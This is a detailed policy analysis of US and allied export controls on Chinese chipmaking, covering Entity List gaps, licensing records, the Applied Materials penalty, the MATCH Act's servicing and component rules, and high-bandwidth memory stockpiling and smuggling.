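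The committee infers that Lam may have shifted its sales from listed companies to other companies doing the same work. It names SwaySure, Pengxinxu (PST) and SiEn, which it connects with Huawei's network of fabs. BIS did not list them until December 2024. Annual totals cannot prove that one company took over another's orders, and new fabs buy a lot of equipment in any case. Whatever the motive, Lam could legally ship the machines, and the new companies had spent billions of dollars by the time BIS listed them.

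BIS tried to solve part of this problem with the affiliates rule of September 2025. If a company on the Entity List owns at least 50% of another company, the same restrictions apply to the second company and to any company in which the second owns at least 50%. BIS would no longer have to list each subsidiary by name.

BIS suspended the rule on 10 November 2025 as part of a trade truce with China. The suspension was due to end a year later, but the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended it until 10 January 2027. Until then, an unlisted subsidiary of a listed company can buy equipment without an Entity List licence, unless its own fab or the machine triggers one of the other tests.

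Even if the affiliates rule were in force, it would miss companies that share an owner with a listed company if the owner itself is not listed. The committee found that an investment company owned by the city of Shenzhen owns the chipmakers SwaySure, Pengxinxu and Pengxinwei, as well as the toolmaker SiCarrier. BIS listed Pengxinwei in December 2022, two years before the other two chipmakers. The rule would not have covered those two in the meantime, because Pengxinwei did not own them and BIS had not listed their common parent. A listed owner can also avoid the rule by keeping its stake just below half.

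BIS's warning signs fill some of these gaps. Since December 2024, a supplier has had to investigate a new customer if its managers or lead engineers also work for a listed company, or if it orders a machine designed for a listed company. These checks work best when people and designs move openly between companies.

A fab making 28 nm chips might be connected to one making 7 nm chips by an enclosed bridge for moving wafers, so machines in the first building could do some of the work for the second. BIS treats each building as a separate facility, but if wafers can pass between them during production, it presumes that both make advanced chips. A supplier who disagrees has to ask BIS for an opinion before shipping without a licence. BIS assesses buildings with no physical connection separately, even when the same company owns both.

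One commenter on the 2022 rules warned BIS that Chinese foundries might resell whole production lines to companies making military products. BIS replied that such transfers already need a licence and that toolmakers usually have staff on site who help run the machines. That is a fairly good safeguard for an immersion scanner, which is hard to move and harder to restart without its manufacturer, but a much weaker one for smaller machines that a fab can maintain by itself.

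The committee writes that China "could be diverting" NXT:1980i scanners from older production lines to advanced ones, but it has not established how much diversion there is. Its proposed remedies include tracking devices in the machines and regular inspections by toolmakers. A countrywide ban would make most of this monitoring unnecessary for new machines, but it would not reveal where the existing ones are.

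### Licences for SMIC and the Applied Materials case

When BIS put SMIC on the Entity List in December 2020, it adopted a presumption of denial only for equipment "uniquely required" to make chips at 10 nm or below, and it reviewed everything else case by case. Few machines are uniquely required for those chips, since a fab can use most etching and deposition machines for several generations of chips.

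The committee obtained the licensing records of two toolmakers, which it does not name. Most of their applications to supply SMIC and its affiliates succeeded:

| | First toolmaker, January 2021 to December 2024 | Second toolmaker, January 2021 to September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 196 | 66 |
| Approved | 110 | 39 |
| Denied | 22 | 5 |
| Returned without action | 32 | 13 |
| Pending | 32 | 9 |

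BIS approved 83% of the first company's requests and 89% of the second's, excluding returned and pending applications. The records don't identify the machines. The committee thinks the approved exports were very likely not advanced equipment, so they may have complied fully with the policy. Still, the approvals show that SMIC's listing fell far short of an embargo.

Applied Materials did not wait for all of its licences. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) in its *Order Relating to Applied Materials Inc. and Applied Materials Korea* (2026), the company made ion implanters, which bombard wafers with ions, in Gloucester, Massachusetts. In spring 2020, it began planning to finish some of the machines in South Korea because it expected restrictions on SMIC. BIS wrote to the company on 25 September 2020 that it needed a licence for many shipments to SMIC. The next day, a manager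 told staff to "go into hyper drive" on Korea.

Under the new arrangement, workers in Gloucester partly built each machine and sent it to Korea with the remaining parts. A subsidiary there completed and tested the machine, then shipped it to SMIC. Applied Materials was also applying for licences to send the same kind of equipment directly from Massachusetts. It apparently believed that final assembly in Korea took the machines outside US jurisdiction, but BIS considered them American goods that had merely passed through Korea.

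The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) counted 54 shipments and two attempted shipments between November 2020 and July 2022, worth about $126 million. In February 2026 Applied Materials agreed to pay about $252 million, the legal maximum, and to undergo audits of its export compliance. The penalty was the second-largest BIS had ever imposed, according to its *Applied Materials to Pay $252 Million Penalty to BIS* (2026). The Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission closed their own investigations without action, according to a Reuters report summarised by TrendForce.

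The penalty was about 1% of the company's 2022 revenue and came more than three years after the last attempted shipment. SMIC kept the machines it had received. BIS did win the maximum fine, but it was investigating an American company with American records. It would have much more trouble building such a case against a front company in Shenzhen.

These implanters were not on the countrywide list. Before September 2020 Applied Materials could sell them to SMIC without a licence, and for years afterwards it could still do so to SMIC affiliates that BIS had not listed. A countrywide control would have applied to listed and unlisted companies alike, but it would not have settled the argument over whether a machine finished in Korea was American.

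### Whether to ban machines for the whole country

The Select Committee's main proposal is a countrywide licence requirement, with a presumption of denial, for every machine that can process 300 mm wafers. Advanced fabs use only this size, so the rule would cover every machine on an advanced production line. It would also be nearly impossible to design around, whereas toolmakers can adjust a machine to stay just outside a limit on a specification such as overlay or deposition temperature.

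Fabs use 300 mm wafers for most chips at about 90 nm and below, so a ban on all equipment for these wafers goes far beyond limiting China's production of AI chips. The committee accepts this because it also wants to limit China's production of older chips, which weapons use in large numbers, and to prevent the United States and its allies from depending on Chinese supplies. BIS has taken a narrower view since 2022 and said it wanted to interfere with ordinary trade no more than national security required.

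A broad ban also covers many machines that China could get elsewhere. In 2015 BIS lifted its controls on a type of plasma etching machine because countries outside the Wassenaar Arrangement, the main international group for such controls, were selling it. The committee would allow licences where a Chinese company already makes a comparable machine in quantity. But Chinese toolmakers would then still face foreign competition where they have made progress, and face none where they are weakest.

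The two sides disagree most about the effect on those toolmakers. Companies that commented on the 2022 rules argued that buyers would turn to suppliers outside US control. A Chinese fab that cannot buy from Lam or Tokyo Electron has to buy a Chinese etching machine, even a poor one, and its engineers will then help improve it. The committee replies that China has been trying to replace foreign machines since at least 2015 and will continue whatever the United States does. It thinks narrow controls help China most, because Chinese companies can replace a few restricted machines at a time while testing them in fabs full of foreign equipment. Under a full ban, they would have to replace everything at once, with fewer fabs to learn from.

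The committee's argument is convincing for lithography, where China had no commercially viable immersion machine when the committee reported. It is less convincing for etching, cleaning and deposition, where Chinese companies already sell working products and would gain their foreign competitors' customers under a ban. A ban on new machines would mainly stop fabs from expanding, because installed machines could keep running as long as fabs could maintain them. It would not by itself make China's advanced chip production "grind to a halt", as the committee predicts would happen without foreign equipment.

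The MATCH Act takes a narrower approach. As introduced in April 2026, it would have imposed a countrywide ban on immersion scanners and machines that etch at very low temperatures, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*. The sponsors dropped the etching machines from a revised draft two weeks later. The bill also names SMIC, Huawei, Hua Hong and the memory makers CXMT and YMTC, and automatically covers their subsidiaries and affiliates. If the bill became law, BIS could no longer decide case by case which SMIC subsidiary to restrict, and a future president could not lift the restrictions without Congress.

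Even this ban would affect ordinary chips. Fabs use the NXT:1980i for 28 nm production, so China could not buy the scanners it needs for new 28 nm fabs. It could still build fabs for older chips that need only dry lithography machines.

Since December 2024, BIS has been able to let a listed company's fab buy equipment for older chips without individual licences, if the fab does not make advanced chips. The seller must notify BIS 45 days before shipping, report the installation, and confirm every year that the fab is not using the machine for advanced chips. Only one company qualified at first. The arrangement protects production of ordinary chips, but it relies on the seller's ability to see what happens inside the fab. It also excludes immersion scanners and the other machines that BIS considers most useful for advanced production.

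A ban on immersion scanners is the easiest to justify of the countrywide bans under discussion. Chinese fabs cannot make 7 nm chips without these machines, cannot yet buy a Chinese equivalent that works in volume production, and have responded to the current rules by buying more of the permitted model. The main drawback is that the ban would also restrict new Chinese capacity at 28 nm and nearby nodes. Extending it to all 300 mm equipment would put a much larger part of the world's ordinary chip supply at risk and would help Chinese toolmakers in the markets where they can already compete.

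## Controls on servicing, spare parts and components

A ban on new machines does not cover the ones already in Chinese fabs. ASML sold 418 lithography machines in 2024, and 59% of them, nearly 250, went to China, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP. These machines need regular adjustment, repairs and new parts, and their makers do much of this servicing. American companies have needed a licence to service machines in China's advanced fabs since October 2022, while ASML and Tokyo Electron can continue servicing theirs.

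Chinese toolmakers also depend on foreign companies for the lasers, lenses and power supplies in their machines. Controls on those parts work more slowly than a ban on servicing, because they affect machines not yet built.

### Why a machine still needs its maker

ASML and Tokyo Electron keep full-time engineers in their customers' fabs, according to *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, an article in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology. The engineers calibrate the machines, replace worn parts and fix faults. Fabs run their machines day and night, so every hour of downtime reduces output.

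The light source is one of the parts of an immersion scanner that wear out. It is an excimer laser, which produces pulses of 193 nm light by sending an electric discharge through a gas mixture containing argon and fluorine. The discharge uses up the fluorine and erodes the electrodes, so the laser needs fresh gas and, periodically, a new discharge chamber. ASML's scanners usually get their lasers from Cymer, an American company that ASML owns, or from Gigaphoton of Japan.

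Calibration matters most for the finest patterns. Heat and wear gradually worsen a scanner's overlay (how accurately it aligns a chip's layers), and a 28 nm process tolerates more error than a 7 nm one. A badly maintained scanner may therefore become useless for AI chips but still print chips made with older processes.

In an etching machine, the plasma that removes material from the wafer also attacks the inside of the chamber, so the fab must keep replacing the parts around the wafer. Chipmaking machines also run on software from their makers, who update it and use it to trace faults, sometimes from another country.

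### What American companies had to stop doing

The October 2022 rules also covered machines that a fab had bought legally years before. Without a licence, Lam could no longer send an engineer to repair one of its etching machines in an advanced-node fab in China, or send the fab a replacement part. Within days, American suppliers pulled their engineers out of YMTC, China's largest maker of NAND flash memory.

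The Dutch government, by contrast, still allowed servicing and repair in China in April 2026, according to van Gerven (2026), in *US bill targets ASML’s immersion business in China with expanded export curbs*. One of the seven repair centres that ASML highlighted in its 2024 annual report is in China. ChinaTalk reports that Tokyo Electron also still services machines in advanced fabs, and argues that this is unfair to American toolmakers. It estimates that servicing in China brings in up to 25% of allied companies' total income. That looks too high, since ASML's entire Chinese business, including new machines, brought in 27% of its revenue in 2025.

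ASML still needs US licences for some of this work. The Select Committee found that in 2023 and 2024 ASML applied several times for licences to send goods to its Chinese repair subsidiaries and to SwaySure and SiEn, two fabs that the committee links to Huawei. BIS had approved none of these applications when the committee saw the records. The committee concludes that ASML was trying to use its American subsidiaries to meet all of the fabs' maintenance needs. The United States therefore already controls some of the parts ASML uses for repairs. For example, a laser chamber made in California is an American product and needs a US licence to go to an advanced fab in China, even if a Dutch company installs it.

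### What the MATCH Act would change

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), the revised text of the MATCH Act, defines servicing broadly to include installation, calibration, repair, refurbishing, testing, diagnosis, software updates, training, troubleshooting and advice on good maintenance. Remote help also counts, so an engineer in the Netherlands who talked a colleague in Shanghai through a repair would be servicing the machine.

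As introduced in early April 2026, the bill required a licence for all servicing in the fabs it covered, with a policy of denial. ASML would have had to stop all activities the bill defined as servicing, even answering technical questions. Freifeld reported for Reuters that month that the revised version keeps the licence requirement but drops the policy of denial.

This concession is limited because the bill treats parts separately. The revised text still calls for a presumption of denial for exports to covered fabs of anything the United States could bring under its jurisdiction, including any product that contains a chip made with American tools. An ASML engineer might get permission to visit SMIC but not to bring a new laser. ChinaTalk considers it unclear whether Cymer and Gigaphoton could keep delivering lasers, but the text seems to rule out deliveries to covered fabs unless the government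 makes an exception.

| | As introduced | Revised in April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Servicing in covered advanced fabs | Licence, with a policy of denial | Licence, with no policy of denial |
| Parts for those fabs | Policy of denial | Presumption of denial |
| Servicing immersion scanners in other Chinese-owned fabs | Licence, with a policy of denial | Licence, with no policy of denial |
| Existing foreign-owned fabs in China | Exempt | Exempt |

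The third row follows from the bill's definition of a countrywide control, which includes servicing. A Chinese fab that makes only 28 nm chips would therefore also depend on licences to maintain its scanners.

A Dutch engineer who adjusts a Dutch machine in China may not be supplying any goods or technology under US jurisdiction. To restrict this work, the bill suggests using an existing rule against servicing goods obtained or used in breach of US controls. The Select Committee, which had proposed the same approach, argues that advanced Chinese fabs have probably acquired some equipment illegally, or will make chips in violation of the rules, so anyone who services their machines should need a licence. The argument is hard to apply to a scanner that ASML delivered legally under a Dutch licence, unless BIS can show that the fab is using it to make prohibited chips.

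The MATCH Act was close to a vote in early December. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reports that a senior House Republican released the text of the annual defence bill on 8 December with three measures on chips. The MATCH Act is one of them, according to *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026), the news site AIAIAI.FYI's summary of a Bloomberg report. A version of the Act submitted to the House in June as an amendment to the defence bill also asked allies to require licences for servicing, but applied a presumption of denial only to exports (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026).

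### Would Chinese fabs stop within a year?

ChinaTalk reports that some experts, whom it does not name, believe all the ASML and Tokyo Electron machines in China's advanced fabs would be inoperable within a year without the two companies' support. Whether this is plausible depends on how often the machines develop faults that normally only the maker can fix, and how many of those faults the fabs could learn to fix themselves.

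A simple model shows how much depends on the second point. Let r be the number of such faults per machine per year, and f the share that the fab manages to repair without the maker. If faults occur at random and an unrepaired fault puts a machine out of use for good, the share of machines still working after t years is

e^(−r × (1 − f) × t)

If the fab can repair none of these faults, r must be about 3 (one fault per machine every four months) for 95% of its machines to stop within a year. The table holds this invented fault rate constant and varies the share of faults the fab can repair.

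| Share of faults the fab can repair | Machines working after 1 year | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | Almost none |
| Half | 22% | 1% |
| 90% | 74% | 41% |

A fab that could repair half of the faults would still lose most of its machines in the first year. A fab that could repair 90% would lose only about a quarter in that year, although it would keep losing more after that. The one-year forecast is therefore reasonable only if Chinese fabs have little repair capacity of their own.

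China probably already has many of the engineers it needs for routine servicing. ASML and Tokyo Electron hire most of their service engineers for China locally, and ChinaTalk says the industry also uses subcontractors, which in China would be Chinese companies. If the foreign toolmakers left, these engineers could keep fixing the same machines for a Chinese employer, probably at higher pay. But they would no longer have the toolmaker's help with difficult faults, and some of ASML's specialists come from abroad.

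Parts are a bigger problem than labour. Beijing RSLaser makes light sources that might replace Cymer's or Gigaphoton's, and unauthorised suppliers already sell copies of many other parts. Fabs could also stockpile parts before a ban took effect, since the bill would give allied governments months to act first. Once the stocks ran out, they could strip some scanners to repair others. This would work better in China than in most places because its fabs have bought many scanners of the same model, the NXT:1980i. But each scanner has only one main lens, so a fab that needs a lens has to disable a working scanner or find one that has failed for another reason.

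When fabs at SMIC and YMTC lost American service in 2022, neither company came close to stopping production within a year. The Select Committee reports that SMIC was making 7 nm chips for Huawei in 2023. YMTC was still important enough in 2026 for CSIS to warn that disrupting production there and at CXMT would put more pressure on memory prices around the world.

However, those fabs had lost only part of their foreign support. ASML still serviced their scanners, Tokyo Electron still serviced its etching and deposition machines, and American companies still sold to some restricted buyers. The committee found that China's advanced logic capacity had grown only slowly since 2020, but the ban on American servicing is only one of several possible reasons. The experience since 2022 shows that fabs can cope without American engineers for etching, deposition and inspection machines, but it is little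 evidence of whether they could cope without ASML.

China has no good replacement for ASML's scanners. TrendForce's *U.S. May Push Near-Total ASML China Ban on DUV Sales and Servicing* (2026) cites a target of about five Chinese immersion machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027, while China imported 95 DUV machines in 2025. ChinaTalk thinks Chinese etching and deposition machines are at or near the level that advanced chips require, though China could not quickly build enough to replace all of Tokyo Electron's. It expects that a failure of ASML's scanners could end China's advanced chipmaking for some years.

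A complete ban on servicing and parts would therefore be more likely to cause a decline over several years than a sudden halt. Output of 7 nm chips would probably fall first, because making them requires the best-calibrated scanners. SMIC could slow the decline by taking scanners from less advanced fabs, but some of the lost output would then be chips for cars and appliances. CSIS expects an abrupt end to ASML's servicing to reduce capacity at CXMT and YMTC, which would also hurt memory buyers outside China.

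A ban would also have disadvantages for the United States. BIS relies partly on toolmakers' staff to notice when a fab moves a machine or uses it for advanced chips, and it would lose that information. Experienced engineers might also go to work for SiCarrier or another Chinese toolmaker that wants to replace ASML. The Select Committee itself suggests that BIS could license servicing needed to protect "the integrity of the underlying export-controlled item", and gives some lithography machines as an example. If BIS used that exception widely, ASML could keep maintaining the machines that China finds hardest to replace.

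Governments have good reason to require licences for maintenance without refusing them all. BIS or an allied government could let ASML maintain scanners that make older chips, on condition that its engineers report how the fab uses them, and refuse if the fab starts making AI chips. This would preserve the threat to withdraw maintenance, which loses most of its force once the engineers have left. It would work only if officials were willing to refuse licences, but BIS approved most of the applications to supply SMIC after 2020.

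### Parts for Chinese toolmakers

Chipmaking equipment companies often buy half or more of their components from other suppliers, according to the Select Committee. A Chinese toolmaker can therefore design its own machine but still need imported parts to build it. The revised MATCH Act tells US agencies to consider controls on several kinds of component, including light sources, optics, electrostatic chucks and radio-frequency power generators. If they leave one out, they must explain why to Congress.

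| Component | What it does | How hard it is to replace |
|---|---|---|
| Scanner optics | Shrink the mask's pattern and focus it on the wafer | Very hard; even ASML depends on Zeiss |
| Laser light source | Produces the ultraviolet light | Hard; RSLaser is a possible Chinese supplier |
| Wafer stage | Moves and positions the wafer | Hard for advanced scanners, because errors add to overlay |
| Electrostatic chuck | Holds the wafer flat with electric charge and helps control its temperature | Hard for demanding processes |
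| Radio-frequency generator and matching network | Power the plasma in etching and deposition machines | Hard where the process needs very stable power |
| Valves, pumps and control electronics | Control gases, maintain the vacuum and run the machine | Mixed; other industries use many similar parts |

Optics and lasers are the best targets because a scanner cannot print anything without them and very few companies make them. The Select Committee says Chinese toolmakers have looked for unusual and less efficient designs because they lack optics as good as Zeiss's. SiCarrier has a subsidiary, ZETOP, that makes optical machinery.

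Matching networks are less well known, but a plasma machine works badly without a good one. A typical generator is built to drive a load with a resistance of 50 ohms, while a plasma's resistance, R, may be much lower. If resistance is the only difference, the share of the power that bounces back is

((R − 50) / (R + 50))²

Without a matching network, a 5-ohm plasma would reflect about two-thirds of the power back to the generator. The network makes the plasma look like a 50-ohm load, and it has to keep adjusting as the gas and pressure change. If it responds too slowly, the etching becomes uneven and yield falls.

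Ordinary valves, pumps and electronics are hard to control because they have many buyers and often pass through distributors, so a supplier may not know they will end up in a chipmaking machine. The most specialised versions are easier to control because fewer companies make them.

US rules already cover part of this trade. A seller needs a licence to supply American goods on the control list if it knows that a Chinese company will use them to develop or produce specified chipmaking equipment. Toolmakers on the Entity List, such as SiCarrier, face wider restrictions. The main gap is components from allied countries, such as Gigaphoton's lasers and Zeiss's optics. The Select Committee wants the foreign direct product rule to apply to every Chinese toolmaker on the Entity List. It also wants BIS to ask the industry which components matter, accept confidential answers and update its list every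 year.

The revised version of the MATCH Act goes further by counting any facility of a Chinese chipmaking equipment company as a covered facility, even if the company makes machines only for older chips. A Japanese company that wanted to sell lasers to a Chinese scanner maker would face a presumption of denial from its own government or, if Japan did not adopt the controls, a US prohibition.

A component ban takes longer than a servicing ban to reduce chip output. In an invented example, a Chinese toolmaker builds 20 scanners a year and has enough foreign lasers in stock for one more year. If a component ban begins in January 2027, the lasers last until the end of that year, and scanner production falls in 2028. If a fab needs another year to install new scanners and bring them into full production, chip output falls short of plan only in 2029. A servicing ban that began on the same day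 could reduce output in 2027. But a scanner can work for decades, so each one the company fails to build means many years of lost production.

As with whole machines, a ban on parts could slow Chinese companies down or give them a protected market. A slowdown is most likely for scanners, since a shortage of any one essential part holds up the whole machine. A ban on parts that several Chinese companies already make would probably help those companies.

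Component and servicing controls also affect each other, because the same laser can be a spare part for an ASML scanner or a component of a new Chinese one. If Gigaphoton is allowed to supply spares to a 28 nm fab, someone has to check that the lasers stay there. If Gigaphoton is barred from supplying them, RSLaser has to supply both the fabs and the Chinese scanner makers, and each laser it sells to keep an ASML machine running leaves one fewer for new Chinese scanners.

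## Controls on high-bandwidth memory

SMIC can make logic dies for Huawei's AI chips, but most of the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in those chips has come from South Korea. In December 2024 the United States restricted sales of this memory to China, along with some of the machines that Chinese companies need to make their own.

### How manufacturers build a stack

An HBM stack contains eight or more DRAM dies on top of a base die that handles communication with the processor. The manufacturer makes the DRAM dies on wafers, as it would for ordinary memory, and then adds vertical connections called through-silicon vias:

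1. An etching machine makes thousands of deep, narrow holes in each die.
2. Deposition machines line the holes and fill them with copper.
3. Workers glue the wafer to a carrier and grind its back until it is about 50 micrometres thick, thinner than most human hairs. Another etching machine removes the last of the silicon covering the ends of the copper.
4. The manufacturer cuts up the wafer, stacks the dies that passed testing, and joins them with tiny solder bumps.

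The finished stack exchanges data with the processor over 1,024 lines at once. In HBM3E, the version in many current AI chips, each line carries at least 9.2 gigabits per second, which adds up to about 1.2 terabytes (TB) per second.

Huawei's Ascend 950 shows how much high-bandwidth memory (HBM) can increase a chip's memory bandwidth, because it comes in two versions with the same logic dies. Epoch AI thinks the 950PR uses something close to LPDDR, the low-power memory in phones, which gives it a bandwidth of 1.6 TB per second. The 950DT uses HBM and reaches 4 TB per second.

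Bandwidth matters most when a language model is generating its answer. The model first processes the user's whole prompt in a stage called prefill, which takes a lot of arithmetic for each byte the chip reads. In the next stage, decode, it generates the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the chip has to read the model's parameters again for every token. If the parameters take up 80 gigabytes (GB), reading them takes 50 milliseconds on the 950PR and 20 on the 950DT. A chip serving one user could therefore generate at most 20 tokens a second with the 950PR's slower memory and 50 with the 950DT's HBM, however fast its logic dies were.

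### The December 2024 rule

BIS defined the restricted memory by its bandwidth density:

bandwidth density = bandwidth in GB per second / area in square millimetres

Exporting memory requires a licence if its bandwidth density exceeds 2 GB per second per mm². A stack that delivers 1,200 GB per second from an area of 110 mm² has a density of about 11. Every HBM stack in production in 2024 exceeded the limit, while ordinary memory is far below it. Because the limit applies to bandwidth per unit of area, chip designers cannot avoid it by using more, smaller stacks.

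The licence requirement covers China, Macau and other countries under a US arms embargo, as well as Chinese-owned companies elsewhere. By default, BIS refuses applications for Chinese buyers and approves those for foreign-owned companies in China.

The US foreign direct product rule for AI chips now extends to high-bandwidth memory (HBM), according to Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024). The rule covers HBM from the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix, even if it contains no American parts, because they make it with American technology and machines. They therefore need a US licence to ship HBM to Huawei, but not to ship the same product to TSMC for an Nvidia chip. The exemption for equipment from allied countries does not apply to memory.

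The rule has a licence exception for older HBM with a density below 3.3. The seller must have its headquarters in the United States or an allied country, sell directly to the company that designed the finished chip, and ship directly to the packaging plant. If the packaging company is Chinese, it must return the finished chips to the seller, who counts the stacks in them. The seller must investigate any discrepancy of more than 1% and report it to BIS if it remains unexplained. The finished chip must also stay below the limits for restricted AI chips, so the exception does not cover HBM for Huawei's Ascend chips.

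A temporary general licence also lets foreign companies send HBM to China for assembly and testing if the final user is elsewhere. It expires on 31 December 2026, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of BIS’s December 5, 2024, Chip Controls*.

The most troublesome exclusion is for HBM already packaged with a processor, if the package's main function is processing. BIS reasoned that its limits on AI chips would cover such products. But those limits depend mainly on arithmetic performance, so a package with a weak processor and a lot of valuable memory can fall below them.

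### Seven million stacks in a month

BIS published the rule on 2 December 2024 but gave memory companies until 31 December to comply. Patel and colleagues estimate that Chinese companies accumulated 13 million stacks before the deadline, 11.4 million of them directly from Samsung. About 7 million arrived in that last month.

Buyers had expected the rule for months because officials and the press had discussed it openly. Samsung had reason to sell because it had won little HBM business from Western AI chip designers. Patel and colleagues believe that Samsung's Chinese customers passed the memory on to Huawei. The new rule did not yet forbid these sales, although the older restrictions on Huawei would have applied if Samsung had known where the memory was going.

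An Ascend 910C uses eight stacks, so 13 million stacks would be enough for about 1.6 million chips. The 7 million stacks from the last month alone could supply 875,000, more than all the AI chips Huawei shipped in 2025. BIS gave a month's notice, which therefore delayed the effect of its rule by about a year.

### Smuggling inside other chips

After the rule took effect, memory continued to reach China attached to processors. Patel and colleagues allege that two companies, CoAsia Electronics and Faraday, supplied HBM in packages whose processors did not work. The companies' revenue later returned to normal, so Patel and colleagues think the practice stopped after they publicised it.

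Smuggling high-bandwidth memory (HBM) into China by soldering it onto useless processors was spreading again in late 2026, according to The Information's *How Smugglers Get Expensive Memory Chips to China from South Korea*. TechRadar's *Smugglers are reportedly soldering top-tier HBM onto deliberately useless processors* says that the memory comes from Samsung and SK Hynix, and that workshops in Shenzhen remove it for reuse. Some Chinese companies also buy HBM through offices or partners abroad, according to Wang, Xie and Patel (2026) in *China’s CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents*.

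These shipments probably break the rule, since processing can hardly be the main function of a package with a useless processor. But a customs officer sees only a packaged chip with papers describing it as a low-end product. BIS could make this harder by limiting the amount of HBM in any package sent to China, whatever its processor can do, though some legitimate products would then need licences.

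*HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) reports that Huawei has told some customers to find their own memory, and quotes a Shenzhen broker's price of about $4,000. If that is the price of one 36 GB stack, it works out to about $110 per GB. Epoch AI assumed $15 per GB when it estimated the volume of smuggling from unusual increases in CoAsia's and Faraday's revenue. The distributors would have received less than a Shenzhen broker charges, but if they received much more than $15 per GB, they sold less memory for the same revenue and the estimate is too high. Smuggling by other routes would make the estimate too low. Epoch AI calls its estimate highly speculative.

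### Where Huawei's memory comes from in 2026

Epoch AI matched each of Huawei's AI chips with the memory that fits it and arrived at a total of 1.5 million chips for 2026:

| Chip | Memory | Estimated number |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably from CXMT | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM, from the stockpile and 2025 smuggling | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM, from CXMT and the smaller company XMC | 240,000 |
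| Ascend 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 |

Half of the chips have no HBM, about a third have foreign HBM, and only about one in six has Chinese HBM. Most of the foreign memory comes from a stockpile that Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up this year.

The total agrees with a *Wall Street Journal* report that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million chips, but the figure of 240,000 is less certain. In late November, *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reported that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume and that Huawei was shipping HBM without naming its source. Huawei's request that customers find their own memory also suggests that Chinese supply was disappointing. If so, Huawei either made fewer 950DTs than Epoch AI expected or used more smuggled memory in them.

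Huawei announced the 950PR as a chip with HBM developed in-house, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei unveils Ascend roadmap backed by in-house HBM*. Epoch AI doubts that the memory is HBM, because its bandwidth is low and a picture said to show the chip has the memory too far from the logic dies for HBM. It does not rule out a custom design between HBM and another type of memory.

### How fast CXMT can expand

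CXMT had capacity for about 265,000 DRAM wafers a month at the end of 2025 but used only about 5,000 of that for HBM. Wang and colleagues expect its HBM capacity to reach 30,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026, 55,000 by the end of 2027 and 100,000 in 2028.

Many of these wafers will produce little usable memory. For HBM3 stacks of eight dies, Wang and colleagues assume that 35% of the dies work and 70% of the stacks survive assembly, which gives an overall yield of about 25%. Established companies get 85 to 90% working dies from a comparable process for ordinary DRAM.

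Taller stacks are even harder to make. If 70% of eight-die stacks work and each added die carries the same risk, then about 96% of the stacking steps succeed. At that rate, only about 59% of 12-die stacks would work. The thin dies can also crack or warp, and taller stacks are harder to cool.

CXMT began making small quantities of HBM3E in August 2026, according to The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips*. It planned to start full production around the end of the year, though only slightly more than 20% of its output was usable, according to a Reuters report cited by ServerNews' *Китайская CXMT начнёт производство передовой памяти HBM3E* (2026). HardverFokusz.hu's *2026 végén indul a CXMT HBM3E tömeggyártása* (2026) says CXMT's HBM3E stacks have eight dies and perform more like HBM3. Hess (2026), in *CXMT to start HBM3E production despite low yields amid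 tight domestic market*, attributes the decision to start production at such a low yield to China's memory shortage.

Export controls are only part of the reason for CXMT's slow start in HBM. A wafer of ordinary DRAM gives CXMT more than three times as many bits as a wafer of HBM, and at 2026 prices it earns a higher profit margin. The prospectus for CXMT's stock market listing sets out plans to spend 29.5 billion yuan (about $4.1 billion) without mentioning HBM. Wang and colleagues expect the Chinese government to push the company towards HBM anyway. CXMT would have less reason to resist if memory prices fell.

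Epoch AI combined these wafer forecasts with its own assumptions to compare Huawei's supply of Chinese-made HBM with Nvidia's total supply. It estimates that Nvidia will have 73 times as much usable HBM in 2026 and 11 times as much in 2028. The main assumptions are:

- Huawei gets 75% of CXMT's HBM in 2026 and 65% in 2028, as other Chinese chip designers take more.
- XMC makes a tenth as much as CXMT and sells all of it to Huawei.
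- Nvidia buys 52% of the world's HBM in 2026 and 44% in 2028.
- CXMT's yields improve, and wafers take five months to become finished chips.

Epoch AI assumes that CXMT won't reach 30,000 wafers a month until December 2026. Together with the five-month delay, this assumption cuts Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's chips with Chinese HBM in 2026 by three quarters.

The figure of 73 also leaves out foreign memory. The chips in the table with Chinese HBM contain about 23 million GB, and those with stockpiled or smuggled HBM contain about 63 million GB. Counting both would reduce Nvidia's advantage in 2026 from 73 times to about 20. Huawei's position may therefore improve much less by 2028 than a fall from 73 to 11 suggests, because Chinese production first has to replace the stockpile.

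Epoch AI expects Chinese HBM makers to have more wafers and better yields by 2028. Wang and colleagues expect CXMT to have 12% of the world's HBM wafers that year. On Epoch AI's assumptions, Huawei would get the output of about 9% of the world's HBM wafers, including XMC's, and Nvidia would get 44%, a gap of roughly five to one. Production delays and yields still below those of Nvidia's suppliers would account for most of the remaining difference.

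### The machines CXMT still needs

CXMT already has one of the world's largest DRAM businesses, and it can convert existing lines to HBM by adding machines that make the vertical connections and stack the chips. Patel and colleagues calculate that China could make tens of millions of stacks a year with less than half of CXMT's wafers, and argue that controls on these extra machines could greatly slow the conversion.

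| Step | Main suppliers | US controls |
|---|---|---|
| Etching the holes | Lam Research, Tokyo Electron | Cover Lam's machines but not Tokyo Electron's |
| Lining the holes and filling them with copper | Applied Materials, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron | Licence required |
| Thinning the wafers | Disco and Accretech of Japan | Few restrictions |
| Gluing wafers to carriers | SUSS MicroTec of Germany, EV Group of Austria | None |
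| Joining the dies | Hanmi of South Korea, Besi of the Netherlands | Restrictions on some newer machines |

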